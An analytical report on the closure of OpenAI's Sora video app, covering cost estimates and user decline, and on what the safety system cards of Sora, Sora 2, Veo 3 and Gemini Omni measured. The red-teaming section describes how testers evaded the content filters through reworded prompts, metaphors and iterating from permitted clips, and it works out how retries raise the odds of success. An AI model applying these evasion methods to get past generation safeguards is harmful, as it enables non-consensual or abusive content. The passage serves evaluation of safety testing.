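Forbes published the higher figure in November 2025. It started from the cost of a single clip, as worked out by Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* quotes the steps. Mathivanan assumed that a ten-second video takes about 40 minutes of chip time in total, for example ten minutes on four chips at once, and that renting a chip costs just under $2 an hour. That comes to about $1.30 per clip. Forbes then estimated the number of clips:

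4.5 million users × 25% × 10 clips a day ≈ 11.3 million clips a day

11.3 million clips × $1.30 ≈ $14.7 million a day

Over a year, that would be about $5.4 billion.

The cost per clip is the better-supported half of this calculation. AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis called it "reasonable", according to Dataconomy (2025), and OpenAI was charging developers $1 for a ten-second Sora 2 clip. In Delavande and colleagues' test, the larger version of WAN2.1 took 31 minutes on one chip to make a five-second clip, which would cost about a dollar at the same chip rental rate. Sora 2 is a different model, so this shows only that 40 minutes is a plausible guess.

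The number of clips is much less certain. Forbes wrote of 4.5 million users, but Dataconomy describes the same 4.5 million as downloads by Halloween, and many people who install an app soon stop opening it. The 25% has some support, because Altman told employees in October 2025 that 20% to 30% of Sora users made videos, according to a person who heard him and spoke to The Information. He added that most of them shared their videos privately, which would mean at most 15% of users posted to the feed, half the share Sahai gave Sequoia Capital. The figure of ten clips a day came from Kourabi and is the hardest input to check.

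The estimate also implies that making 11.3 million clips a day, at 40 minutes each, would keep more than 300,000 chips running around the clock. That seems like a lot for an app that, according to Altman, would not get a large share of OpenAI's computing power.

Still, Forbes's estimate may not have been far off for the app's busiest weeks. By Sahai's own count, users made almost seven million videos a day, which would have cost about $9 million a day at $1.30 each.

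Forbes presented its total as a rough estimate, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Some later articles presented the figure without that uncertainty. Two days after OpenAI announced the closure, PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) stated as fact that Sora had cost $15 million a day.

### The reported loss of $1 million a day

The lower figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which investigated the closure after the announcement. According to Kotaku, one "person familiar with the matter" told the newspaper that Sora was "losing roughly a million dollars a day". At $1.30 a clip, $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips, a fifteenth of the number in the Forbes estimate.

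Most of the gap could come from the number of people and how much each of them made. The Journal reported that Sora peaked at about 1 million daily users and later fell below 500,000. OpenAI also reduced the number of free clips. By March 2026 the limit was about five a day, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Putting these figures into the same formula gives much smaller totals:

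| Assumption | Clips a day | Cost a day at $1.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbes: 4.5 million users, a quarter making 10 clips each | 11.3 million | $14.7 million |
| Sahai's count, autumn 2025 | Almost 7 million | About $9 million |
| 1 million users, a quarter making 10 | 2.5 million | $3.3 million |
| 500,000 users, a quarter making 10 | 1.25 million | $1.6 million |
| 500,000 users, a quarter making 5 | 625,000 | $0.8 million |

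The last row is close to the Journal's figure, so both reports may be roughly right if Forbes described the app near its peak and the Journal's source described it months later. This is a guess, because the published summaries of the Journal's report don't say which period the loss covers. OpenAI may also have found ways to make each clip more cheaply in the meantime.

The two figures also measure different things. Forbes estimated the computing bill before any income. A loss is costs minus income, and those costs may include salaries, moderation and the training of new models. Several outlets did not distinguish clearly between the two. For example, in *OpenAI’s Sora Reportedly Burns $1 Million A Day*, de Boer described the whole sum as computing costs.

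The app's own sales were too small to explain much of the gap. But *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that most of Sora's revenue came from paid ChatGPT subscriptions, which cost $20 or $200 a month. The subscriptions also covered everything else in ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to decide how much of each payment to count as Sora's. If it counted a large part, the computing bill could have been well above $1 million a day.

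### Free clips and paying users

Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Is Reportedly Burning a Ludicrous Amount of Cash on Sora* that at the end of October 2025 OpenAI limited users to 30 free videos a day and began selling about ten more for $4. Mathivanan estimates that someone who used all 30 cost OpenAI $39 a day, nearly as much as two months of ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI also lost money on the extra videos, which sold for about 40 cents each and cost about $1.30 to make.

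Peebles said on 30 October that "the economics are currently completely unsustainable". He warned that OpenAI would eventually have to reduce the free allowance because it would not have enough chips for a growing number of users, and told people to enjoy the "crazy usage limits" in the meantime.

Lloyd Walmsley, an analyst at the financial group Mizuho, told Forbes that this was a classic internet strategy, in which a company builds an audience first and works out how to make money from it later. The strategy depends on keeping that audience.

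### How many people used Sora?

The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people downloaded Sora 0.5 million times in September 2025, 2.5 million in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. These add up to 9.6 million, the total ForkLog reports. The November peak probably overstates the app's growth in popularity, because the Android version came out that month and brought in people who could not have installed it before. Downloads fell in December, when people usually install more apps because many have just been given new phones.

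Other published counts don't match these:

- Appfigures' figures give only 3 million downloads by the end of October, a third less than the 4.5 million in the Forbes estimate.
- De Boer gives 6.1 million downloads for November, almost twice the Appfigures number, and 1.1 million for February. She does not name the source of the data.

Analytics firms estimate downloads from samples and app store rankings, so their figures often differ widely. One firm may also count repeat installations that another leaves out. The sources give different audience sizes, but all show a steep fall after November.

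Spending also fell by roughly a third from December to January. *OpenAI’s Sora app sees 45% decline in downloads* (Gülen, 2026) reports an Appfigures estimate that people spent $367,000 in the app in January, or about $12,000 a day. PetaPixel puts the app's lifetime income at $1.4 million, which would cover less than two days of the loss the Journal reported.

Downloads measure new users, so they can fall even if every existing user stays. The number of daily users is better evidence that people left. If Sora had 9.6 million downloads by the end of January and fewer than 500,000 daily users, it had only about one daily user for every 20 downloads. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sources and the Journal's figure has no exact date.

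Interest outside the app faded as well. Sherwood News looked at Instagram and YouTube accounts that reposted Sora clips and found that their most successful posts all came from the first week or two after launch.

In February 2026, Altman said in TBPN's *Sam Altman Responds to Anthropic’s Attack Ads* (2026) that people loved making videos, but OpenAI had not found a way to make them really love watching other people's. He said the most common use was something like a joke for a group chat. This is a serious weakness for an app built around a feed, because someone who sends a clip to five friends on another service gives other Sora users nothing to watch.

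MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) attributes some of the decline to OpenAI's restrictions on celebrities' likenesses. The restrictions may have contributed, but they came within weeks of the launch, when the novelty would have begun to wear off anyway. Downloads also rose in November, after OpenAI started to tighten its rules.

### The Disney agreement

In December 2025 Disney became the first major Hollywood studio to license its characters to OpenAI. Sora users would get to make short videos with more than 200 of them, including characters from *Star Wars* and Marvel films. Disney would stream a selection of these videos on Disney+ and use OpenAI's technology across the company. According to the announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, the first character videos were due in early 2026.

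Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a stake in the company, though some reports described the investment as a payment for Sora. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and involved no cash licence fee.

The agreement gave OpenAI a possible way to improve the weak feed. Altman told TBPN that few people would want to watch a clip of him with a *Star Wars* character, but that he might enjoy making one. So even he expected the characters to encourage making videos more than watching them. He wanted to "open the floodgates" and offer all the characters at once, though he said Disney had some different opinions about the rollout.

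The two companies never got that far. Disney learned that OpenAI was closing Sora about an hour before the public did, according to Kotaku's summary of the Journal's report. Altman later said that when he told Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, the first response was "I get it" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Opens Up About Telling CEO of Disney*). Disney's public statement was polite too. An anonymous source told Axios that no money had changed hands, and Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, called the agreement a "handshake" deal.

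OpenAI therefore gave up a prospective $1 billion investment, as much as Sora would have lost in almost three years at $1 million a day. But OpenAI would have had to give Disney shares for the money, so it would not have been profit, and OpenAI could look for other investors without running a video app. Losing the characters and a large customer probably mattered more. Altman said in early April that the companies were still discussing other ways to work together, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*.

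### What OpenAI said about the closure

On the record, OpenAI's executives and spokespeople have consistently given limited compute as the main reason for closing Sora. A spokesperson told Engadget that OpenAI was ending Sora "as we focus and compute demand grows". The finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company was "facing a lack of compute" and often held back models and features for that reason. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reported that she did not rule out a return to creative tools.

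Altman agreed in his first interview after the announcement. "It's always about compute," he said, adding that OpenAI needed its chips and staff for automated researchers and automated companies. He compared the decision to the period around GPT-3, an earlier language model, when OpenAI dropped several projects that were going well, including robotics. (The Sora team's new task is to simulate the physical world, partly to help robots.)

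None of these statements mentions the falling number of users, the losses or the misuse of people's likenesses. A chip shortage is a less embarrassing explanation for OpenAI than a loss of interest in the app, so the company's account needs checking against other evidence.

### What anonymous sources added

The Journal's sources also gave chips as a reason for the closure. They said that before the announcement OpenAI had moved Sora's computing power to a new model code-named Spud, which was meant to run its coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model for use inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled video generation altogether.

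Other outlets drew different conclusions from the same report. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, wrote that OpenAI closed Sora because it wanted the chips for something else, not because of the bills or the legal risks. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* concluded that the costs had become too high to sustain. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* gave the most weight to competition from Anthropic, and added that some people at OpenAI worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand.

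These explanations overlap because cost and chips are largely the same problem. The five-second WAN2.1 clip that Delavande and colleagues measured used 415 watt-hours, or about four cents of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of the estimated $1.30 for a Sora clip is therefore rent for the chips. When a company can't get enough chips at any price, the rent understates what a clip costs, since the same chips could have done more valuable work. By Mathivanan's figures, even 770,000 clips a day would occupy about 21,000 chips around the clock.

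OpenAI had good reason to want those chips for business products. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed another anonymously sourced Journal report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business software. Heath, who was at OpenAI's headquarters the day of the announcement, described employees as under "tremendous pressure" to catch up.

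### Weighing the explanations

The chip shortage has the best evidence. Executives gave it on the record, several reporters heard it independently, and it fits what OpenAI did. The company closed the developer interface as well as the app, and dropped the plan to put video into ChatGPT. If the feed had been the only problem, OpenAI could have closed the app and kept selling clips to developers, who were paying about a dollar for each one. (It did keep the interface open for five more months, so it can't have needed every last chip immediately.)

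The timing also fits. Sora's downloads were already falling steeply in December and January. Yet about seven weeks before the closure, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said publicly that the app was "really nailing creation" and hinted that video would come to ChatGPT, according to Heath. OpenAI released new Sora features in March and updated its safety rules the day before it announced the closure. By then it had finished the first and largest stage of Spud's training and needed computing power to offer the model to customers. Executives rarely criticise their own products, so Simo's praise is weak evidence of her private view, but OpenAI would probably not have kept adding features to an app it had decided to close months earlier.

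But a chip shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI closed Sora in particular, since ChatGPT also uses a great many chips and nobody suggested closing it. The Decoder considered Sora's lack of growth probably decisive, because OpenAI would not have closed a fast-growing app. That seems right, although Sora needed fewer chips as people left, so closing it freed less computing power than it would have in October.

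The larger saving may have come from not training the next model. By March 2026, Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th on Artificial Analysis' comparison of text-to-video models, behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to train a new model, and estimates based on the price of a clip leave out that cost. OpenAI most likely closed Sora because it was short of chips and Sora had too few regular users to justify training a new model.

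Brand and copyright problems probably made it easier for OpenAI to decide to close Sora. Axios noted that celebrities' estates had complained about Sora videos, and that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT from bereaved families and from parents. But the only evidence that such concerns influenced the closure is one anonymously sourced report and journalists' inferences. These concerns are also a weaker explanation for closing the developer interface, which did not allow real people or copyrighted characters by default.

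Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, was angry that companies seem to change course for business reasons and not because of harm. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre published an excerpt containing his comments to The Verge. OpenAI's statements give him some support, since the company described the closure entirely as a decision about resources. The closure therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI had judged its safeguards inadequate.

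### Would cheaper video solve the problem?

Prices have fallen somewhat since then. Google charged developers about $0.10 per second for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, the same as OpenAI had charged for Sora 2 a year earlier. In November 2026 Nangia announced a 30% reduction for version 1.2, to about $0.07. A ten-second clip now costs about 70 cents instead of a dollar, but the new version can also make 15-second clips, which cost about $1.05, so developers who use the extra length save nothing per clip.

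Such a reduction would not have saved the Sora app. At 70 cents per clip, the $12,000 a day that people spent in the app in January would have paid for about 17,000 clips a day. If a quarter of half a million users had each made five clips a day, they would have made 625,000. OpenAI would have had to cut the cost to about two cents per clip to cover them with the same income, though money from ChatGPT subscriptions would have helped.

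Google's list price is also a poor guide to its costs. The company designs its own AI chips, so it may pay less per clip than a company that rents chips. The 30% reduction could reflect a more efficient model, stronger competition or both. The developer price doesn't show what Google spends on free clips in YouTube and Vids.

Lower costs would not necessarily free up chips, because companies may respond by allowing more free clips, longer clips or higher resolution. If better chips make video cheaper, they will usually make coding models cheaper to run too, so OpenAI would still have had to choose between video and coding. In March 2026 it gave priority to coding and business customers.

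## What did the system cards measure?

The developers' tests are better evidence than Sora's closure of how well the safeguards worked. Four documents cover the main models: OpenAI's system cards for Sora (December 2024) and Sora 2 (September 2025), Google's technical report on Veo 3 (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026).

OpenAI published block rates for both of its models. Google described its methods at some length for Veo 3 and briefly for Omni, but neither document includes a violation rate, the share of test cases where the system produced forbidden content.

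| | Sora | Sora 2 | Veo 3 | Omni Flash, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Outside testers in nine countries | Internal and outside testers, number not given | Internal specialists and recruited participants, number not given | Specialist teams separate from the model's builders, plus automated attacks |
| Test sets | 15,000+ red-team generations; 4,974 pictures for age; about 200 nudity cases; about 500 election prompts | "Thousands" of red-team prompts | 2,240 videos for bias; size of safety sets not given | Not described |
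| Results | Rates for nudity, election content and age | Block rate and over-refusal in six categories | Findings in words | None |
| Failures disclosed | Several ways around the filters | A general warning that some violations may get through | Bias towards lighter skin; "quite good" deepfakes | No safety failures |

### Red teaming the first Sora

From September to December 2024, outside testers tried to make Sora produce forbidden videos. OpenAI thanks 20 of them by name in the system card, along with the data company Scale AI. OpenAI kept changing the safeguards during the testing, so the testers were attacking several versions of the product.

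The testers found that a user could get past the filters with repeated attempts. They learned which words triggered a refusal and tried others. They used metaphors and suggestive wording to imply what they wanted without stating it. They also took the most worrying clip that the filters had allowed and used it as the starting point for the next request. This produced forbidden material that they could not get with a single prompt.

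Sora's editing tools, such as remix and blend, gave testers more ways to try to get past its safeguards. The testers found gaps in the filters for both uploads and finished videos. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger classifiers to stop people turning harmless uploads into sexual, violent or deceptive clips, and it adjusted its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds in response.

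OpenAI did not publish how many of the 15,000 generations broke its rules, or how often the same tricks still worked after the fixes. The 15,000 figure shows how much effort went into the testing, but it can't be used to calculate a block rate.

### Nudity and elections

OpenAI took the prompts for its fixed tests from the artists' programme, the red teamers and its language model GPT-4, which wrote extra examples where real ones were scarce. The company said it had built tests for nudity, deceptive election content, self-harm and violence, but it published results only for the first two.

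The nudity test used N forbidden cases. OpenAI counted how many got past the checks on the request (I) and how many got past the checks on the finished video as well (O):

block rate at input = (N − I) / N = 97.25%

block rate at output = (N − O) / N = 97.59%

Roughly five of about 200 cases got through. With numbers this small, sampling error alone could put the true block rate anywhere from about 94% to 99%.

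The two rates are also nearly identical, so the output checks stopped hardly anything that the input checks had missed. That is a little surprising for a second line of defence, but it may only mean that the remaining cases were hard for both. (The gap of 0.34 percentage points is less than one case in 200, so OpenAI's "~200" must be loose or the two figures must come from different sets. Eight misses and then seven out of 291 would fit exactly.)

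OpenAI used about 500 synthetic prompts to test a language-model filter for deceptive election content. The filter caught 98.23% of the forbidden prompts, and its precision was 88.80%, so about one in nine of the prompts it blocked was harmless. OpenAI did not say how many of the prompts were forbidden. Both percentages would fit if the filter caught 222 of 226 forbidden prompts and blocked 28 harmless ones, about a tenth of the harmless prompts, but other counts are possible.

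Synthetic prompts are easy to produce and let a developer cover many situations, but they probably resemble each other more than real requests do. People who want to deceive voters also have a reason to make their requests look innocent. I expect the filter to do worse on these requests, but the card includes no test on real attempts.

### The age classifier

OpenAI gave the most detail about a classifier that judges whether a picture shows a real child. The company wanted it to reject realistic children but allow cartoons, sketches and other fictitious ones, provided they were not sexual. The test set had 4,974 pictures of four kinds:

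| Picture | Number | Flagged as a real child | Correct, from the counts | Correct, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

The printed accuracies for the two groups of adults appear to be swapped. The counts add up to the card's totals, and they give 1,334 correct out of 1,370 for realistic adults and 958 out of 965 for fictitious ones. (The remaining difference of 0.01 points looks like a rounding error.)

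The mistake makes the classifier look more accurate on photos of real adults than it was. The classifier wrongly flagged about one in 38 of these photos as showing children, while the printed figure implies one in 139. Adults in the pilot group who uploaded photos of themselves risked being flagged this way.

The classifier's precision comes from all the pictures it flagged:

1,555 / (1,555 + 36 + 7 + 323) = 1,555 / 1,921 = 80.95%

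Pictures of fictitious children account for 323 of the 366 wrong flags. Without them, precision would be about 97%. These errors are consistent with the cautious approach OpenAI described for content involving minors, since blocking a cartoon does much less harm than animating a photo of a real child.

The classifier missed 34 realistic children, or about one in 47. A miss didn't necessarily lead to a harmful video, because separate checks looked for sexual content involving minors and for known abuse images. But the card doesn't break down the results by age or race. A classifier that caught every small child could still miss many 17-year-olds, and OpenAI acknowledged that such models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups.

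### How OpenAI tested Sora 2

For Sora 2, OpenAI tested the filters on videos that an unrestricted model had already made. The procedure had four steps:

1. Red teamers wrote prompts designed to get around the rules, and OpenAI sorted them by use case and policy area.
2. OpenAI ran each prompt through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, meaning one that tries to carry out requests without refusing.
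3. It graded the resulting videos and turned them into an automated test.
4. It ran the product's real filters over the video frames, captions and audio transcripts, and measured how well they blocked forbidden material and let harmless material through.

The second step makes the test harder and more useful, because the filters would have had little to catch if the ordinary model had refused many of the prompts. OpenAI can also repeat an automated test whenever it changes a filter.

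The grading may be a weak point, because OpenAI does not say who or what did it. If an AI model did the grading and tended to miss the same harms as the filters, a harmful clip that both missed would be counted as harmless and correctly allowed.

OpenAI published results for six categories. The last two columns below convert its percentages into errors per 1,000 cases:

| Category | Block rate (not_unsafe) | Harmless cases allowed (not_overrefuse) | Forbidden cases missed per 1,000 | Harmless cases blocked per 1,000 |
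|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 | 38 |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 | 30 |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 | 9 |

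Self-harm has both the best block rate and the worst over-refusal, which is what a strict cut-off would produce.

Cut-offs can't explain all the differences, though. The filters did better on extremism than on violence by both measures, so either they are better at telling forbidden from harmless cases there, or the test cases were easier. Likewise, they did better by both measures on sexual content with a real person's likeness than on sexual content without one. OpenAI may have put more work into the likeness filters because a mistake there has an identifiable victim.

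These results aren't directly comparable with the first Sora's 97.59% for nudity. The two cards use different models, prompts and categories, so a higher or lower percentage doesn't show that the safeguards improved or got worse.

The number of cases behind each row is also unknown. OpenAI spread its "thousands" of prompts over at least six categories. If the row for sexual content with a likeness had 500 forbidden cases, 98.40% would mean eight misses, and with sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 97% to 99%.

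OpenAI disclosed less about the testers than it had for the first Sora. It mentioned internal red teamers and outside members of its Red Team Network, but not their names, their countries or how many generations they ran. The outside testers wrote prompts, tried forbidden uploads and attacked the app's safeguards, but none of the six rows gives a separate result for uploads or for the app's controls.

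### What 98.40% means at scale

A block rate that sounds high can still let through many videos in a popular app. As an illustration, suppose that Sora received 11.3 million requests a day, the number of daily clips in the Forbes cost estimate, and that one in 1,000 sought sexual content of a real person. The filters would miss 1.6% of those:

11,300,000 × 0.001 × 0.016 ≈ 180 a day

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented because OpenAI has not published the real share, so this calculation does not estimate what happened on Sora. At one in 10,000, about 18 requests a day would get through. The 11.3 million is also probably too high for most of the app's life. With the seven million daily videos that Sora's product lead reported, and a share of one in 1,000, about 110 requests a day would get through.

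The calculation also assumes that the filters work as well on the public as they did in the test. They might do better, because most people are less skilled than red teamers, or worse, because users may find tricks that the red teamers never tried. OpenAI labels the rate "at output", and it isn't clear whether the rate includes requests the prompt check would have stopped earlier. If it doesn't, the whole safety stack would block more than 98.40%.

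Repeated attempts can also raise the chance of getting a video through. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, ten attempts would give someone about a 15% chance of at least one success, and 43 would give them about a 50% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. The same prompt may fail every time, and OpenAI can suspend an account that keeps trying, but people also learn from refusals, as the first Sora's testers showed.

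A clip that gets through doesn't necessarily reach an audience, since the user may delete it or keep it private, or the feed's stricter limits may block it. But a clip sent to just a few acquaintances can still harm the person it shows.

### What Google disclosed about Veo 3

Google reported testing Veo 3 for more kinds of harm than OpenAI did for either version of Sora. Its technical report covers child abuse, hate speech, harassment, misinformation, deepfakes, sexual content and violence, as well as bias and dangerous capabilities. The report gives nearly all its findings in words rather than numbers.

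Google tested Veo, with its recommended filters, on prompts designed to produce violence, hate and sexualised content, and found that its safeguards "effectively reduced" violations. That phrase could describe a fall from 50% to 20% or from 2% to 0.1%. Google also found policy violations in separate pre-release tests and wrote that it had fixed "specific issues" before launch, without naming them.

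It isn't entirely clear who did the red teaming. The technical report describes internal specialists and recruited participants, while Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) mentions internal and external teams. Neither gives the number of people or attempts. The technical report also says there were four forms of evaluation but lists only three. The model card includes a fourth, a review by Google DeepMind's safety council, which may be the missing one.

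The bias test has the clearest design. Google used Veo to generate 16 videos for each of 140 professions, or 2,240 in all, then sorted the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. Veo appeared to generate people with lighter skin more often when the prompt did not specify race, but Google did not publish the size of the difference. In smaller tests, Veo wrongly associated some words with particular groups of people.

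Google also tested Veo for dangerous capabilities. Its testers checked whether Veo could make tutorials on basic hacking skills, viral videos to raise money, or training material for harmful robots. They found little evidence of risk, partly because Veo was poor at writing text and often made small errors that marked a clip as "clearly fake". Veo also tended to produce cinematic footage with frequent cuts, which made it harder for Veo to imitate the rougher look of a real coercive video. In tests on radiological and nuclear material, explosives and missiles, its pictures were too inaccurate to help an attacker much.

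The finding about visible errors now looks too optimistic. Within weeks, viewers were mistaking Veo clips for real news reports, even with a Veo label in the corner. Google's testers assessed whether the model could enable serious crimes, and a clip that wouldn't enable one can still fool someone scrolling on a phone.

Google considered deepfakes the only notable capability in this group. Veo could make "quite good" ones from a picture, although Google judged them worse than those from specialised tools and harder to control, especially in speech. This finding is the most relevant to the colleague whose photo someone uploads, but Google gave no figure for how often its filters would stop such an upload.

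Google did give figures for its quality tests. For the Veo 3 model card, human raters compared the model with its competitors on 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound, and Google tested image-to-video on another 355 pairs of pictures and text. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), the card for a later version, also gives the new model's overall win rate against Veo 3.1 Fast, which was 54.6% across 1,000 text prompts and 47.2% across 646 prompts with pictures. But it covers the safety result in one sentence, which reports no regression compared with Veo 3.1. Without the older model's violation rate, readers can't judge how safe the new one is.

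### Omni's missing results

The May 2026 card for Omni Flash gives even less detail. It lists automated and human evaluations during development, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, automated red teaming, and a review before release. It gives no results, test sizes or examples of attacks that worked. The most specific safety disclosure is that Google was withholding speech editing.

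Google also postponed publishing results for Omni's capabilities, including video editing and generation from text or pictures. Google DeepMind promised to share them when developers and business customers got access. Both groups got access on 30 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*.

Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, shows that the company has since updated the Omni Flash card, on 27 August, and the Omni 1.2 Flash card, on 5 November. The updated cards may include the promised capability results or new safety figures. But in November, Google's public product page for Omni, Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*, still gave only the list of test types, with no violation rates. It described the model's editing and generation results as "exceptional".

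Google publishes some safety figures for its text models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* compares that model with its predecessor and reports changes of −3.1% in an automated safety test of text replies, −2.3% in one with picture inputs, and −10.4% in unjustified refusals. These figures show only the change between models, so they are less informative than OpenAI's block rates, but readers can still track them.

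The index dates both the Omni card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which covers a text model, to 19 May 2026, the day Omni launched. The Flash card lists results from some of Google's internal safety tests. So Google already had a format for publishing such results, but did not use it for the video model.

### What none of them reported testing

None of the four documents reports a result for impersonation of the dead. OpenAI wrote that Sora 2 would block videos of real people unless they had consented through cameo, and a dead person can't record one. The rule therefore protected the dead only if OpenAI counted them as real people, and the card doesn't mention them. The only likeness row in the results covers sexual content, so it would not include a clip of a dead singer advertising a product.

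The same gap affects living people. A clip of the colleague staggering out of the office party isn't sexual, violent, extremist or political, and it doesn't show self-harm, so filters with perfect scores in all six categories could still let it through. OpenAI had a rule against using his likeness without permission, but published no test of how often Sora 2 recognised a real private person.

OpenAI published no results for cameo's identity check either, such as how often someone could pass it with a recording of another person. It is also unclear how reliably Sora followed the restrictions that cameo owners set. The Sora 2 card doesn't mention copyright, although the card for the first Sora mentioned a filter for other companies' content.

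The documents also don't give results by language. Testers of the first Sora came from nine countries, but a filter can work well in English and badly in Thai or Portuguese. Google's card for Gemini 3 Flash has a separate row for safety across languages, so Google knew how to measure this for text.

Developers may have run tests without publishing the results. Google's separate assurance team may have measured many of these things, and OpenAI's red teamers attacked product features that aren't in the table. But outsiders can't use unpublished results to check a safeguard.

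For provenance, OpenAI relied on visible watermarks, C2PA metadata and internal detection tools, and Google relied on SynthID, partly to counter deepfakes. The companies also didn't report in these documents how often the marks survive cropping, compression or screen recording, or how often their detectors recognise a reposted clip. A fairly simple test would be to post 1,000 clips to several social networks, download them again and count how many still carry a mark that a viewer or a detector can find.

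## What do the system cards show about the decision to release?

OpenAI and Google explain many of their individual restrictions in these documents, but not why they judged a model ready to launch. None of the documents gives a pass mark, such as a minimum block rate. None describes a test result that would have stopped or delayed the launch, or records any disagreement among the people involved. For example, Sora 2's filters blocked 95.10% of forbidden violent videos in testing, but the documents don't show whether OpenAI would have launched with 90%.

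OpenAI came closest to a general standard in the first Sora card, where it wrote that it was neither practical nor advisable to prevent every video that could cause harm in the wrong context. In the Sora 2 card, it again warned that some violations might get past its safeguards. Any company running such a service has to accept some risk of harm, but OpenAI did not state how much risk would have been too much.

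Google's report on Veo 3 also doesn't explain how Google weighed the benefits of the model against its risks. It lists benefits such as cheaper prototypes for filmmakers and synthetic data for robotics research, and risks such as fraud and sexual images made without consent.

### Who made the decision?

Google explains the decision more clearly. It says that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews a model's test results before launch to make release decisions. The separate assurance team runs its tests partly to give the council evidence. Each product that uses the model, such as the Gemini app, then goes through its own safety tests and reviews. The report doesn't name the council's members, give their conclusions about Veo 3, or include results from the product reviews.

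Google also writes an internal model card "to enable release", and uses it partly to decide what to tell the public, so the published card is probably a selection from a fuller internal document. For Omni, Google DeepMind lists "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before the release but does not mention the council, though the council may have carried them out.

Neither Sora system card identifies who decided to release the model. In the first, OpenAI thanks nine internal teams, including Legal, Product Policy and Safety Systems, but doesn't indicate whether any of them could have blocked the launch. It also notes that taking part in the testing did not mean endorsing its deployment plans, so the 20 outside testers it names shouldn't be counted as having approved the release. The card doesn't show whether any of them objected.

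### Choices that readers can trace

The watermark is the clearest case in which OpenAI weakened a safeguard to make Sora more useful. OpenAI wrote that knowing whether a video is real may be key to how persuasive it is. But after the artists objected to the visible watermark, OpenAI let paying users download clips without it, which left only metadata that viewers can't see as they scroll past. Only paying ChatGPT subscribers could use Sora at launch, so the exception, read literally, covered every customer, though OpenAI may have limited it to the more expensive plan.

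OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, because few outsiders would otherwise have known how it reached the decision. It gave no such explanation for its later changes. When the Sora app launched, OpenAI put a visible watermark on every video. The system card promised the watermark only for videos made on OpenAI's own app and website, not those made through other companies' products. By March 2026, OpenAI was promising it on only "many" videos.

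The restriction on uploads of people is better evidence of caution, because it can be traced to a test finding. Testers of the first Sora had shown that someone could turn a harmless upload into a sexual, violent or deceptive video. OpenAI then tightened its moderation of uploads with people in them and opened the feature only to a pilot group. It planned to monitor the pilot closely for misuse and for how much users valued the feature, but it set no target for either that would decide when to give more people access.

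Google reasoned differently about deepfakes in the Veo 3 report, where it compared the model with dedicated tools. It called Veo 3's deepfakes "quite good" but judged those from dedicated tools better and easier to control, especially in speech.

This argument concerns how much harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Someone who can get a better fake elsewhere gains little from Veo. But Google doesn't name the dedicated tools or describe how it compared them with Veo. The comparison also leaves out ease of use, which Solaiman and colleagues consider at least as important as the release itself. Someone who would never look for a deepfake tool might upload a colleague's photo to an app already on their phone.

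A year later, Gemini Omni could change what people said in a video, but Google withheld that ability from the public. Google doesn't connect this decision with the Veo 3 report, but the restriction preserves the weakness that had made Veo's deepfakes seem less worrying. The restriction is probably the best evidence in Google's documents that a safety judgement changed what the public received.

### The Preparedness Framework and the first Sora

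When OpenAI launched the first Sora, it had a written rule about which models it could release. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. It had four risk categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate a model in each category before and after adding safeguards, and could release it only if every rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

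For persuasion, the ratings were:

| Rating | How persuasive the model's content could be | Could OpenAI release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Yes |
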